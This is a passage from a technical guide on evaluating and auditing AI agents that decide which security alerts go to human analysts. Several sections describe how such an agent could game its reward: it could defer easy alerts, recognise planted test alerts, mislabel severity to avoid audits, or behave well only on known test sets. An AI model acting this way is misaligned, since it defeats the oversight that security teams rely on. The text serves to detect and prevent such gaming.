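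Neither area reflects how much harm errors do if every error counts the same. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that AURC doesn't change if a minor error and a serious one swap places in the ranking. It also shows that weighting each error by its harm isn't a complete remedy, because the result leaves out the benefit of correct answers. In alert triage, the result also leaves out how much harm an analyst's review would prevent. Ranking by expected harm would send the scrambled script to a human before the laptop alert, although reviewing the laptop alert prevents far more harm.

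Comparisons between published areas need care too:

- The area depends on the predictor's overall error rate, so a better predictor can have a lower area with a worse ranking. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a rescaling that sets a random ranking and a perfect one as the two ends. The hard-first ranking gets about 72% of the way from random to perfect, because a perfect ranking would have to pick out the individual errors.
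- It depends on the range of coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a study that hadn't stated its range. Some of the study's figures fitted an area that stopped at 73.7% coverage, and others did not.
- An agent that only answers "accept" or "defer" produces many ties. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over random orderings of tied cases, so that their order in the file doesn't affect the result.
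- Scores from different versions of a model may not be on the same scale. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that an area computed from pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of separate areas. A SOC that retrains its agent each month should therefore calculate one area per version.

#### Why team error has to accompany the curve

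Selective risk, the deferral error ratio and error capture all leave out what happens after a handover. Suppose we add the 100 scrambled scripts to the 1,000 alerts, and the predictor and the analyst each err on 40% of the scripts. The agent can still defer only 100 alerts.

| Measure | Defers the scripts | Defers the hard alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Deferral error ratio | 10.3 | 6.1 |
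| Error capture | 51% | 38% |
| Team errors | 79 | 59 |

A policy that defers the scripts scores better on the first three measures, even though deferring them prevents no errors. An agent trained on any of these measures could learn to send people the alerts that nobody can solve. The same measures would also produce a false alarm about the better policy, whose selective risk is higher only because it leaves the scripts with the machine.

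Team error shows the difference, but a SOC has to compare it with the error of both the machine alone and the analysts alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) describes a case where clinicians did better with a model's help than without it in all six settings, but didn't beat the model alone in any. In the enlarged alert example, the machine alone makes 79 errors and the analysts alone would make 59. Deferring the hard alerts matches the analysts' error count in a fraction of their time.

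Team error can also produce false alarms, because it rises when attackers make alerts harder, even if the agent still chooses well which alerts to defer. An agent trained to reduce team error, with no penalty for requesting reviews, could defer every alert.

### Breakdowns by severity, type and novelty

An agent can do well overall and still withhold the most important alerts from humans. Suppose 10 of the 100 hard alerts in the original example are critical, and the agent defers the other 90 hard alerts and 10 easy ones. It captures 69% of the predictor's errors and leaves 21 errors, 16 fewer than random deferral. But it captures none of the three expected errors on critical alerts.

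A SOC should calculate error capture, team error and the gain over random separately for each severity level and alert type, because an overall average can hide possible differences between groups. In a chest X-ray study by Palomba and colleagues, doctors were up to 26 points more accurate than the model on the male patients that the best system deferred. For female patients, the gains were smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't prove that the benefit differed between the sexes, because one estimate can be clear and another unclear by chance.

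False alarms usually come from checking many small groups. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Palomba and colleagues ran 665 tests and required a p-value below 0.0000752 for significance, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%. A SOC could instead treat an alarm as a reason to collect more labels for that group.

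Severity should come from something the predictor and the agent don't control, such as the importance of the affected machine. Jalalvand and colleagues describe critical alerts that were misranked, and a breakdown by predicted priority would have counted them as normal. Even with independent categories, an agent trained to meet a target in each one could do so by deferring the easiest alerts in that category. Comparing the agent with random deferral inside each category makes this harder.

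To look for the lucky streaks described earlier, a SOC can separately group alerts by how many times analysts have already reviewed that kind, then calculate the deferral rate in each group. A careful agent defers unfamiliar alerts more often. If analysts have reviewed a kind only five times and the agent now always accepts it, that kind deserves attention. This check doesn't require knowing the true answers, but it does require a reliable way to decide which alerts are of the same kind.

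A measure based on alert novelty can raise a false alarm when a new backup server produces alerts that look unfamiliar but are as harmless as the old ones. An agent rewarded for deferring novel alerts could exploit the same weakness by choosing trivial alerts with an unusual address or file name.

### Review time and disagreement between analysts

When true answers are scarce, long reviews and disagreement between analysts give some indirect evidence that alerts are hard. If two analysts in the example review the same alerts separately, they disagree on 18% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones, again assuming two possible verdicts and independent errors. If the agent began sending analysts a larger share of easy alerts, reviews would get shorter and analysts would disagree less often.

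Either change can be a false alarm. Alerts like the employee's login from abroad would be quick to review and cause little disagreement, but they would be well worth an analyst's time. Shadow predictions help distinguish a queue of such alerts from a useless one. Quick reviews are probably useful if analysts often overturn the predictions, but near-constant agreement suggests that the queue contains only easy cases.

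An agent could score well on these measures by sending analysts the scripts, even though reviewing them prevents no errors. The scripts take a long time to read, and two analysts who each err 40% of the time would disagree on 48% of them. Analysts can also disagree because they apply different standards, as may have happened in Ghifiardi and Rachman's trial. If both analysts see the predictor's verdict first, they may agree because both are following it, so the second analyst should work without seeing the verdict or the first analyst's answer.

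### Changes in the queue during training

If a deferral agent learns to game its reward, the measures should change during training. To check, a developer can save copies of the agent at regular intervals and run each one on the same old alerts with known answers. Because the alerts and the predictor stay fixed, any change in the measures comes from the agent.

The warning sign is a reward that rises while error capture falls. Under the earlier reward for correct and quick reviews, an agent that switches from deferring random alerts to deferring easy ones raises its score from 88.6 to 94, which on its own would look like successful training. But error capture falls from 10% to 2.6%, and the team's errors rise from 37 to 39.

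Averages over a long period can hide such a change. If an agent defers only hard alerts in January and only easy ones in June, its deferral error ratio is 0.24 for June but about 5.9 for the two months combined. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found a similar effect when a language-model agent repeatedly estimated its chance of answering a question correctly. The agent was underconfident in early steps and overconfident in later ones, so its errors partly cancelled when pooled.

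The size of the error at each step was also inconclusive. The largest was 0.289, compared with 0.125 overall, but simulations showed that small groups could easily produce such a difference by chance. Lin and colleagues found the shift when they kept the sign of each gap. A SOC can do the same by subtracting the error rate on accepted alerts from the rate on deferred ones each week. In the example, this gap is 29 points for the hard-only policy and about −3 points for the easy-only one.

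A falling gap can be a false alarm in live use. If a new version of the predictor handles alerts that used to be hard, the error rate on them will drop before the agent has had time to change what it defers. Running the old and new versions on the same alerts would show whether this had happened.

Making stability part of the reward would be a mistake, because an agent could satisfy it by keeping whatever mix it started with, however bad. Lin and colleagues similarly warn that training agents on measures of their own uncertainty may encourage them to manipulate the measure without fixing the errors behind it. Developers should therefore keep the set of old alerts out of training, or the agent may learn to defer well only on those alerts. The set also becomes outdated as attackers change their methods, so a SOC has to keep adding recent alerts, including some that the agent accepted.

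## Audits of the alerts no human saw

Measures such as error capture require true answers for accepted alerts, and no analysis of the existing log can supply them. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for filters that choose which documents people will read, such as the ones lawyers use to find relevant files. A deferral agent is such a filter, and its accepted alerts correspond to the unread documents.

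The proof compares two SOCs whose logs contain the same alerts, deferrals and analysts' answers. In one SOC every accepted verdict is right, and in the other every one is wrong. Any method that uses only the log gives both SOCs the same result. If its upper limit on hidden errors is to hold 95% of the time, it must do so in the second SOC too, so at least 95% of the time the limit will equal the total number of accepted alerts. For the easy-only policy in the 1,000-alert example, the log is compatible with 0 to 900 errors among the accepted alerts, while the expected number is 38.

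A SOC could get a lower limit by assuming that the predictor's confidence scores are accurate. But the assumption would cover alerts that nobody has checked, and such scores were unreliable on Saketos and colleagues' medical questions.

### Running a random audit

In a random audit, people review a chance sample of the alerts that would otherwise get no human verdict. It could work as follows:

1. The agent decides first. Once it has logged its decision, separate software selects each unreviewed alert with a fixed probability, for example 1 in 45, or about 20 of 900 a day. The draw should include any alerts that the agent never reached, since nobody reviews those either.
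2. The selected alerts join the ordinary queue in shuffled order, on the same screen as deferred alerts. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, a notice that the model had deferred changed how accurate people were, and a notice that says "audit" might do so too.
3. The analyst gives a verdict without seeing the predictor's verdict or explanation. If deferred alerts normally display a verdict, its absence would give the audit away, so the SOC should hide the verdict on every alert until the analyst has answered.
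4. A second reviewer independently examines the alerts on which the analyst and the predictor disagree, those the analyst marks as hard, and a few of the others. The few others matter because the analyst and the predictor can make the same mistake.
5. The log stores the predictor's verdict, the analyst's first answer and the settled answer separately.

Researchers already use most of these precautions when they check automatic labels. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), the reviewer saw the source text but not the AI's labels or reasons. For *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three people separately judged 400 items drawn at random from 6,913 and discussed their disagreements only afterwards. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which checked document-redaction software, selected each document by an independent random draw and got 103 documents instead of the planned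 100.

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) used fixed random seeds to sample the records it had rejected. A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates random choices, and saving it lets others repeat the draw. In a SOC, the agent must not have access to the seed, because it could then work out which alerts the audit would select.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees also require the filter to be fixed before anyone looks at the audit's answers. A SOC can retrain the agent on those answers, but it then needs a new audit to judge the retrained agent. An audit of an agent that keeps learning describes the alerts it has already accepted and may be a poor guide to next month's. In Jalalvand and colleagues' system, the agent uses a store of checked alerts in its later decisions, so the SOC should count the errors before adding the audit's answers to that store.

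### How many alerts to audit

In the 1,000-alert example, the predictor is wrong on 1.0% of accepted alerts under the hard-only policy and on 4.2% (38 of 900) under the easy-only policy. Suppose the SOC audits 20 accepted alerts a day for ten days and investigates the agent if it finds too many errors. If the error rate is *p*, the probability of finding exactly *k* errors in *n* audits is

(*n* choose *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

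With *n* = 200, this gives the following results.

| Investigate if errors reach | False alarm under the hard-only policy | Detection of the easy-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.2% | 97.1% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 85.2% |

Five errors is a reasonable trigger. The formula treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the 200 alerts are drawn from 9,000. If they all came from a single day's 900 alerts, the false-alarm rate would be 3.0% with exactly 9 errors among the 900, and the detection rate would be 95.0% with exactly 38. An audit of 100 alerts with a trigger of three does worse, with a false-alarm rate of 7.9% and a detection rate of 80%.

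The audit takes about 20 minutes a day under the hard-only policy and 40 under the easy-only one, where some of the sampled alerts are hard. A SOC that repeated it 26 times a year would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. After an alarm, the SOC could audit another 200 alerts. A good agent would fail both audits 0.3% of the time, and the easy-only agent 86% of the time.

This audit can't distinguish an agent that defers easy alerts from one that defers at random. The error rate among accepted alerts is 4.2% under the easy-only policy and 3.9% under random deferral, and telling them apart would take roughly 32,000 audits. The policies are much easier to tell apart on the deferred alerts, provided the log has shadow predictions. Over ten days, the predictor would make about 10 errors on 1,000 deferred alerts under the easy-only policy and about 39 under random deferral. A low count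 could also mean that the predictor is accurate on all alerts, but the audit of accepted alerts rules that out.

#### When the auditor is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the audit is always right. Suppose instead that a single analyst does the audit, with the usual error rates of 1% on easy alerts and 10% on hard ones, and that the SOC counts every disagreement with the predictor as a predictor error. If each alert has two possible verdicts, and the analyst and predictor err independently, they disagree on 2.0% of accepted alerts under the hard-only policy. With the trigger at five, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 36%.

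Raising the trigger to eight brings the false alarm rate back down to 4.7%, and the audit still detects the easy-only policy 87% of the time. Asking a reliable second reviewer to settle the disagreements works slightly better, detecting the policy 89% of the time with a false alarm rate of 5.0%. This adds little work, because only about 4 of the 200 alerts need settling under the hard-only policy and about 11 under the easy-only one.

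Another option is to correct the total. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe daily random samples at Pinterest, where a language model labels the sampled posts. If the labeller catches a share *r* of real violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable posts, the true rate is

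(measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the alert audit, *r* is the share of predictor errors that the analyst catches, and *f* is the share of correct verdicts that the analyst overturns. If the SOC measured these on easy alerts only, it would use *r* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01. The correction would then give exactly 1.0% for the hard-only policy but 4.6% instead of 4.2% for the easy-only policy, because analysts make more mistakes on hard alerts. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate *r* and *f* on a random part of the same sample.

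All these remedies need a second reviewer, or a set of known answers, that is better than the first analyst. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's trial, three analysts agreed no more often than chance would predict. An audit by any one of them would have measured that analyst's habits as much as the predictor's errors.

### Rare threats

If the audit is looking only for missed attacks, the numbers become much less favourable. Suppose the agent accepts 90,000 alerts in 100 days, the SOC audits 3,000 of them and finds no attack. The highest attack rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

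(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives *p* = 0.0998%. The SOC can be 95% confident that no more than about 90 of the 90,000 alerts were attacks. A single attack in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or 142 alerts.

A handy approximation, the rule of three, puts the limit at 3/*n* after *n* clean audits. The exact requirements are:

| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Audits needed, if all are clean |
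|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The rate in the last row is about the share of alerts that came from true attacks in the SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite. At that rate, nine of 90,000 alerts would come from attacks. Even if the agent had closed all nine, 3,000 random audits would have a 74% chance of missing them all.

Better sampling can reduce the work of an audit only so far if the SOC wants a guarantee that holds wherever the attacks are. To rule out nine or more missed attacks among 90,000 alerts, a simple random audit needs about 25,500 clean results, which takes about 850 hours at two minutes each. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the number of labels any audit needs, even if it uses earlier results to choose each alert. An audit that wrongly gives the all-clear at most 5% of the time and passes a clean pool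 at least 95% of the time needs at least 9,000 labels on average.

Reviewers' mistakes also have a larger effect here. If reviewers recognise only 40% of the attacks they see, the limit after 3,000 clean audits rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. False positives can also make up much of the estimated rate. Dobi and colleagues point out that if the true rate is 0.1% and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items, about half of the apparent violations are false. In an audit for rare attacks, an expert should therefore confirm every attack found, which takes little time because there are so few.

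### Sampling severe or novel alerts more heavily

A SOC usually has some idea which alerts are likely to be missed attacks. It can audit those alerts more often and correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each audited alert by one divided by its probability of selection.

Suppose 9,000 of the 90,000 accepted alerts are severe or unfamiliar and the other 81,000 are routine. The SOC audits a random 1,500 from each group. Each severe or unfamiliar alert then has a 1 in 6 chance of selection, so an attack found in that group gets a weight of 6. Each routine alert has a 1 in 54 chance, so an attack found there gets a weight of 54. The sum of these weights is an unbiased estimate of the number of attacks among all 90,000 alerts.

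The table compares this with 3,000 equal-chance audits, assuming 30 missed attacks. In the middle column, 27 of the 30 are in the severe or novel group, as the SOC expected. In the last column, 27 are in the routine group.

| Result | Equal chances | Weighted, good guess | Weighted, bad guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks found, on average | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Chance of finding none | 36% | 0.7% | 35% |
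| Standard error of the estimated total | 29 | 17 | 38 |
| Upper limit if the audit finds none | 90 | 221 | 221 |

If the guess is good, the weighted audit is almost certain to find at least one attack, and its estimate is more precise than an equal-chance audit's. If the guess is bad, the weighted audit is about as likely to find an attack as an equal-chance audit, but its estimate is noisier because a single attack found in the routine group adds 54 to the total.

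For the audit in the last row, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's limit allows for the possibility that the attacks are in the routine group, where the SOC took fewer samples, and it splits the 5% risk of error between the two groups. Sampling risky alerts more heavily therefore helps the SOC find misses but makes it harder to prove that there are none.

Unequal weights also make the sample less precise for estimating things unrelated to risk, such as average review time. Dobi and colleagues measure this loss with the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). The 3,000 weighted audits have an effective sample size of about 1,830, so they would estimate average review time roughly as precisely as 1,830 equal-chance audits.

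Dobi and colleagues sample posts based on how many people saw them and the risk scores the platform's safety models assign them. They add a small constant to every risk score so that every post has some chance of being selected. An alert audit also needs a minimum chance of selection for every alert, because weighting can't correct for a group of alerts that the audit never samples.

The gain over random sampling depends on how well the risk scores predict errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a method that divides cases into groups and favours the riskier ones within each group. For a model that misread 1% of handwritten digits, the method's mean squared error with 100 labels was about one-ninth that of random sampling. On a set of breast-cancer cases, favouring cases by the model's scores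 alone did slightly worse than random sampling, with a relative efficiency of 0.92. Also dividing the cases into groups raised the efficiency to 1.65. But on another set of digits, efficiency was higher without the groups (3.4) than with them (2.2).

Even heavier sampling can find too few examples of a rare problem. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) oversampled the transcripts that an automatic scanner had flagged. Reaching its target of 100 confirmed violations was still difficult, and its estimates of how many violations the scanner catches had wide margins of error.

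### Comparing what review did with what it would have done

A human wouldn't have prevented every error an audit finds, since some may be on alerts like the scrambled scripts, where the analysts' first answers are wrong as often as the agent's.

Palomba and colleagues' framework makes this distinction. Each alert has two potential results: whether the final verdict is right if the machine decides, and whether it is right if a human decides. The effect of review on that alert is the difference between them. This effect is hard to measure because, as in medicine, normally only one of the two results is known.

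If a SOC has shadow predictions and the true answers for deferred alerts, it can compare the agent's and the human's results on those alerts to calculate the average effect described earlier. If it has only totals, it can divide the gain in overall accuracy by the share of alerts deferred to get the same average. The hard-only policy raises accuracy from 96.1% to 98.1% by deferring 10% of alerts, so the average effect is 20 percentage points per review.

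Neither calculation covers accepted alerts, because knowing the machine's verdict on them doesn't reveal what an analyst would have decided. A random audit supplies the missing half:

| Policy | Effect per review on deferred alerts | Effect a review would have on accepted alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Defers hard alerts | 20 points | 0 |
| Defers at random | 2 points | 2 points |
| Defers easy alerts | 0 | 2.2 points |

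If every error is equally harmful and every review takes the same effort, human review should improve accuracy more on the alerts the agent deferred than on those it accepted. A larger improvement on the accepted alerts is direct evidence that the agent chooses which alerts to defer worse than chance. When harm or effort varies between alerts, the same comparison works with harm prevented in place of accuracy.

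Palomba and colleagues reject an earlier evaluation method because it requires assigning cases to humans partly at random, which they consider impractical or unethical for deferring systems. The concern is reasonable if random assignment might take a patient away from a doctor. An audit only adds human reviews, so its main drawback is the analysts' time it takes.

#### Alerts on either side of the cutoff

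A SOC may lack shadow predictions because a vendor won't release them. The comparison near the agent's cutoff that Palomba and colleagues suggest for this situation is called regression discontinuity. The steps are:

1. Order the alerts by the score that the agent uses to decide.
2. On the accepted side of the cutoff, fit a line showing how the accuracy of final verdicts changes with the score, giving more weight to alerts near the cutoff.
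3. Do the same on the deferred side.
4. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

If nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, the gap is the effect of review on alerts there. In Palomba and colleagues' simulated data, the gap was −36 points when the machine kept 20% of cases, so the system was deferring cases that the machine handled better. The gap was near zero at 40% to 50%, where overall accuracy peaked, and +49 points at 60%.

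The true answers for accepted alerts can't be the machine's own verdicts, because its accuracy on those alerts would then be 100% by definition. The assumption that nothing else changes at the cutoff can also fail, for example if analysts try harder when they know the machine has deferred. Palomba and colleagues can't prove the assumption, but they look for signs that it is false: a pile-up of scores on one side of the cutoff, a gap in some feature that deferral couldn't have affected, or a gap at an invented cutoff. Their data on galaxy photographs failed some of these checks, mainly because most scores were bunched around one value.

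The method can miss selective deferral because it compares only alerts near the cutoff. Suppose an agent scores all 900 easy alerts above the 100 hard ones and defers the top 100. The alerts on both sides of the cutoff are easy, so the gap is zero, and another 800 easy alerts lie between the cutoff and the first hard one.

Varying the cutoff would let the SOC estimate the effect over a somewhat wider range of scores. If the agent deferred 50 alerts on some days and 200 on others, the estimate would cover the scores between those two cutoffs, provided that the analysts and the mix of alerts stayed similar. The hard alerts would still be 700 places from the nearest cutoff. A random audit of the 900 accepted alerts would include hard alerts, since they would make up one in nine of the alerts drawn, on average.

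### Planted test alerts

A SOC can also plant alerts whose answers it knows, such as recordings of past attacks or harmless events that resemble attacks. Every planted attack is a test, so planting avoids the main problem with auditing rare threats. If the agent and the predictor together handle 59 planted attacks without closing any, the SOC can be 95% confident that they would close fewer than 5% of attacks of that kind.

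The guarantee covers only the kind of attack the SOC planted. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse a similar test, which creates variants of known relevant items, for example by paraphrasing or misspelling them, and checks whether the filter still catches them. Their limits hold only for the chosen way of making variants. They also distinguish between the chance that the filter misses at least one variant of an item and the average share of variants it misses. The first is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying until something gets through.

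The source of the planted alerts can also bias the result. Attacks that analysts have already confirmed are the most convenient to use, but analysts found many of them because the agent deferred them, so it will probably defer copies of them too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly point out that relevant documents found among those a filter selected don't represent all relevant documents. Better sources include attacks staged by a separate team, attacks reported by other organisations and misses found in random audits.

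A test for selective deferral also needs planted alerts that the predictor gets wrong but an analyst can solve, and easy ones for comparison. An agent that defers the easy alerts and accepts the others shows the pattern directly. The SOC has to keep planted alerts out of its incident statistics and training data, and make sure nobody isolates a working server because of one.

### Incidents that come to light later

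Investigators sometimes trace a breach to an alert that the agent accepted months earlier. This is strong evidence that the agent left a damaging error unseen, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test. But known incidents are a poor way to estimate how often this happens.

Attacks that do visible damage, such as locking a company's files, are more likely to be discovered than quiet data theft. The attacks that stay hidden may well be the ones that were hardest to recognise. Incidents also reveal only missed threats, not the harmless alerts that the predictor rated too high.

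Missed intrusions take time to come to light, so recent decisions look better than old ones. Suppose 20% of missed intrusions are discovered within a month and 60% within six months. An agent with a constant error rate would then appear to miss three times as many intrusions among six-month-old alerts as among the same number of month-old ones, and a manager might credit the latest update for the apparent improvement. Comparing groups of alerts at the same age avoids this mistake.

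Dobi and colleagues describe a related problem with users' reports of harmful posts. Many people don't report the harmful posts they see, and some sought them out. At Pinterest, the violation rate measured by random sampling correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Incidents are more useful for deciding where to look. If several breaches began with alerts from one cloud service, the SOC can audit that service more heavily and use the random draws to estimate the rate.

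### An agent that can recognise audits

If the SOC draws alerts for audit after the agent has routed them, the draw can't influence the routing, but the agent may still learn which kinds of alert the SOC tends to audit. In the weighted example, a severe or novel alert is nine times as likely to be audited as a routine one. If audited errors lower the agent's reward, hiding errors among routine alerts is safer for the agent. The risk is greatest when the agent controls the information that determines the audit rate. A language model that writes an alert's summary and rates its severity could lower the chance of an audit by calling the alert routine. The SOC should base audit rates on facts that the agent can't change, such as which machine raised the alert, and audit at all hours, not just when the queue is short.

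The agent sees planted alerts before it decides, so it can more easily recognise them as tests. A recorded attack may contain old dates, a test machine's name or too little background activity. An agent that noticed such signs could defer every planted attack to humans, keep closing real ones, and still get a perfect score on the test.

A SOC can test whether planted alerts are recognisable by training a separate model to distinguish them from real ones using only the information available to the agent. If the model does better than chance on new examples of the same kind of event, the agent could learn to do so too. If the model does no better than chance, that is weaker evidence that the agent can't tell them apart, particularly if the agent is a large language model and the separate model is much smaller. The SOC can also compare results from planted alerts with those from random audits.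 If the agent defers 95% of the planted alerts that the predictor gets wrong, but random audits suggest that it defers only 30% of such alerts in ordinary work, the planted alerts are either easier to spot as errors or recognisable as tests.

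## Rewards and rules that discourage selective deferral

Audits reveal errors after an agent has made them. A SOC can also penalize the agent for those errors, which removes much of the incentive to defer easy alerts. It can also restrict the agent's choices so that its behavior depends less on the reward.

### Charging for every error

The rewards that favoured easy alerts mostly ignored the predictor's errors on accepted alerts. A *whole-system cost* includes them:

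cost = *C* × (number of wrong final verdicts) + *c* × (number of reviews).

A training loss can count a wrong verdict whether it came from the predictor or from an analyst. Mozannar and Sontag train on a loss of this kind, and Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, call the share of wrong final verdicts the system error.

Suppose the penalty is 14 for an error and 1 for a review. In the 1,000-alert example, the average penalty for a hard alert is 0.30 × 14 = 4.2 if the agent accepts it and 0.10 × 14 + 1 = 2.4 if the agent defers it. For an easy alert, the average penalty is 0.14 if accepted and 1.14 if deferred. The agent therefore minimizes its average penalty by deferring only the 100 hard alerts, even without a quota.

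| Policy | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers 100 hard alerts | 19 | 266 | 100 | 366 |
| No review | 39 | 546 | 0 | 546 |
| Defers 100 at random | 37 | 518 | 100 | 618 |
| Defers 100 easy alerts | 39 | 546 | 100 | 646 |

The easy-only policy did best on analysts' accuracy, but it has the highest total cost here because it adds 100 reviews that prevent no errors. The exact prices matter little, since deferring the hard alerts lowers the total cost whenever an error costs more than five times as much as a review, whereas deferring the easy ones never lowers it.

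A single *C* is too crude for most SOCs. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) criticises tools that report confidence without relating it to the unequal consequences of false alarms and missed attacks. In the base case of Alves and colleagues' fraud experiments, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant carries 5.7% of the penalty for approving a fraudulent one. A SOC can likewise set separate penalties for false alarms and missed attacks, provided the agent can't set an alert's severity itself. A correct verdict that arrives after the attacker has left should also count as an error, or the agent would face no penalty for late handovers.

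Researchers use this kind of penalty in experiments. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), for example, usually sets the penalty for a consultation at a tenth of the penalty for an error. But these experiments use data with known answers. Saketos and colleagues point out that in live use, the loss from an error on an accepted case stays hidden. A SOC therefore has to estimate it.

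### A penalty based on audits

Suppose the SOC audits each accepted alert with probability *a* and gives the agent a penalty of *C*/*a* for each error it finds, and no penalty otherwise. On average, the penalty equals the true loss from accepting the alert.

To prove this, let *A* be 1 if the SOC audits the alert and 0 otherwise, and let *E* be 1 if the accepted verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise. The charge is then (*C*/*a*) × *A* × *E*. The audit draw doesn't depend on whether the verdict is wrong, so the probability that *A* and *E* are both 1 is *a* × *e*. The expected charge is

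(*C*/*a*) × *a* × *e* = *eC*.

The audit rate cancels out, so it can differ from alert to alert as long as each charge uses that alert's rate and no rate is zero. An agent that considers only its average charge has the same incentives as if someone had checked every alert.

The drawback is that the charges are rare and large. With *C* = 14 and *a* = 5%, each error found costs the agent 280. An accepted hard alert leads to a charge only 1.5% of the time, so there is a 47% chance that the agent could accept 50 of them and pay nothing. The variance of the charge is

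*eC*²(1/*a* − *e*),

which gives a standard deviation of about 34 for a hard alert, compared with an average charge of 4.2. If every error came to light, the standard deviation would be 6.4.

This slows learning considerably. The agent must learn that the average penalty for accepting a hard alert exceeds the 2.4 for deferring it. If the 2.4 is known, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 50 accepted hard alerts when every error is discovered, but only after about 1,430 with a 5% audit. Wrong conclusions are less likely to last than under selective feedback, because audits continue after the agent stops deferring.

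Auditing riskier alerts at a higher rate reduces the noise. If the agent accepted all 1,000 alerts, a 5% audit would cover about 5 hard alerts and 45 easy ones each day. Auditing 25 of each would raise the audit rate for hard alerts to 25% and lower the charge to 56. The agent would then need about 270 accepted hard alerts instead of 1,430. But the audits would take 275 minutes a day instead of 95, because hard alerts take longer to review.

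Developers often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, but a cap can undo this design. If a cap cuts the charge from 280 to 14, accepting a hard alert lowers the agent's reward by only 0.21 on average, far less than deferring it does. With a 5% audit, any cap below 160 makes accepting hard alerts the better choice for the agent. Developers should also apply the charge to the original decision, however late the audit is, so that discounting doesn't shrink it.

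Audits can still miss rare attacks. If nine of 90,000 accepted alerts are attacks, a 5% audit has a 63% chance of finding none of them, in which case the agent receives no penalty.

#### Auditing the analysts' verdicts

The SOC must also audit deferred alerts. If it penalizes the agent only for reviews and for errors on accepted alerts, the agent can avoid the penalty for an error by deferring the alert. For example, the predictor and the analyst each err on 40% of the scrambled scripts. Accepting a script carries an expected penalty of 0.40 × 14 = 5.6, while deferring it carries only the review penalty of 1. The agent saves 4.6 by deferring a script and 3.2 by deferring a hard alert, so the scripts would fill a queue of 100, even though reviewing them would not reduce errors.

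The solution is to audit deferred alerts with probability *b* and charge the agent *C*/*b* for each wrong final verdict the audit finds. The *b* cancels, so the expected charge is *hC*. Deferring a script then costs 5.6 + 1 = 6.6, which is more than accepting it, while deferring a hard alert still costs 2.4. The audit can't take the analyst's verdict as the truth, because that would set *h* to zero.

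The auditors who do these second reviews must be more reliable than the first analyst, but they don't have to be perfect. If they catch the same share *r* of errors among accepted and deferred alerts and never overturn a correct verdict, deferring a hard alert saves 2.8*r* − 1, so the agent continues to defer hard alerts as long as the auditors catch more than 36% of errors. Unequal detection is more harmful, because if auditors hesitate to contradict colleagues and so miss more errors on deferred alerts, the agent's incentive to defer becomes stronger than it should be.

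### Review capacity as a limit

An agent rewarded for meeting a quota of reviews has an incentive to send humans quick, easy alerts. Designers can instead have the agent minimize errors across all alerts, with limited staff time as a constraint. Mozannar et al. and Charusaie and Samadi both describe a cap on the share of cases that go to humans.

Alves and colleagues built a system called DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints) that works this way for fraud alerts. One model estimates whether an application is fraudulent. Another estimates whether each analyst would judge it correctly, and needs only one analyst's past decision per case. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch at once. If *p*(*i*, *d*) is the estimated probability that decider *d* is right about alert *i*, the program maximises

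the sum of *p*(*i*, *d*) over all assigned alerts,

subject to two conditions: each alert has exactly one decider, and each analyst receives the number of alerts that fits the day's capacity. The printed formula says to minimise this sum, evidently a slip, since the text describes maximising it. To account for unequal costs, the models give expensive errors more weight in training.

The agent gets no reward for the number, speed or accuracy of reviews, so it gains nothing by choosing alerts that analysts find easy. Even a minimum human workload need not do harm if the objective counts every final verdict. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets both lower and upper limits on human workload and rewards the accuracy of the system's final decisions. In the 1,000-alert example, if the agent must defer 100 alerts, the system gets 981 verdicts right when the agent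 defers hard alerts and 961 when it defers easy ones, so that reward favours deferring hard alerts.

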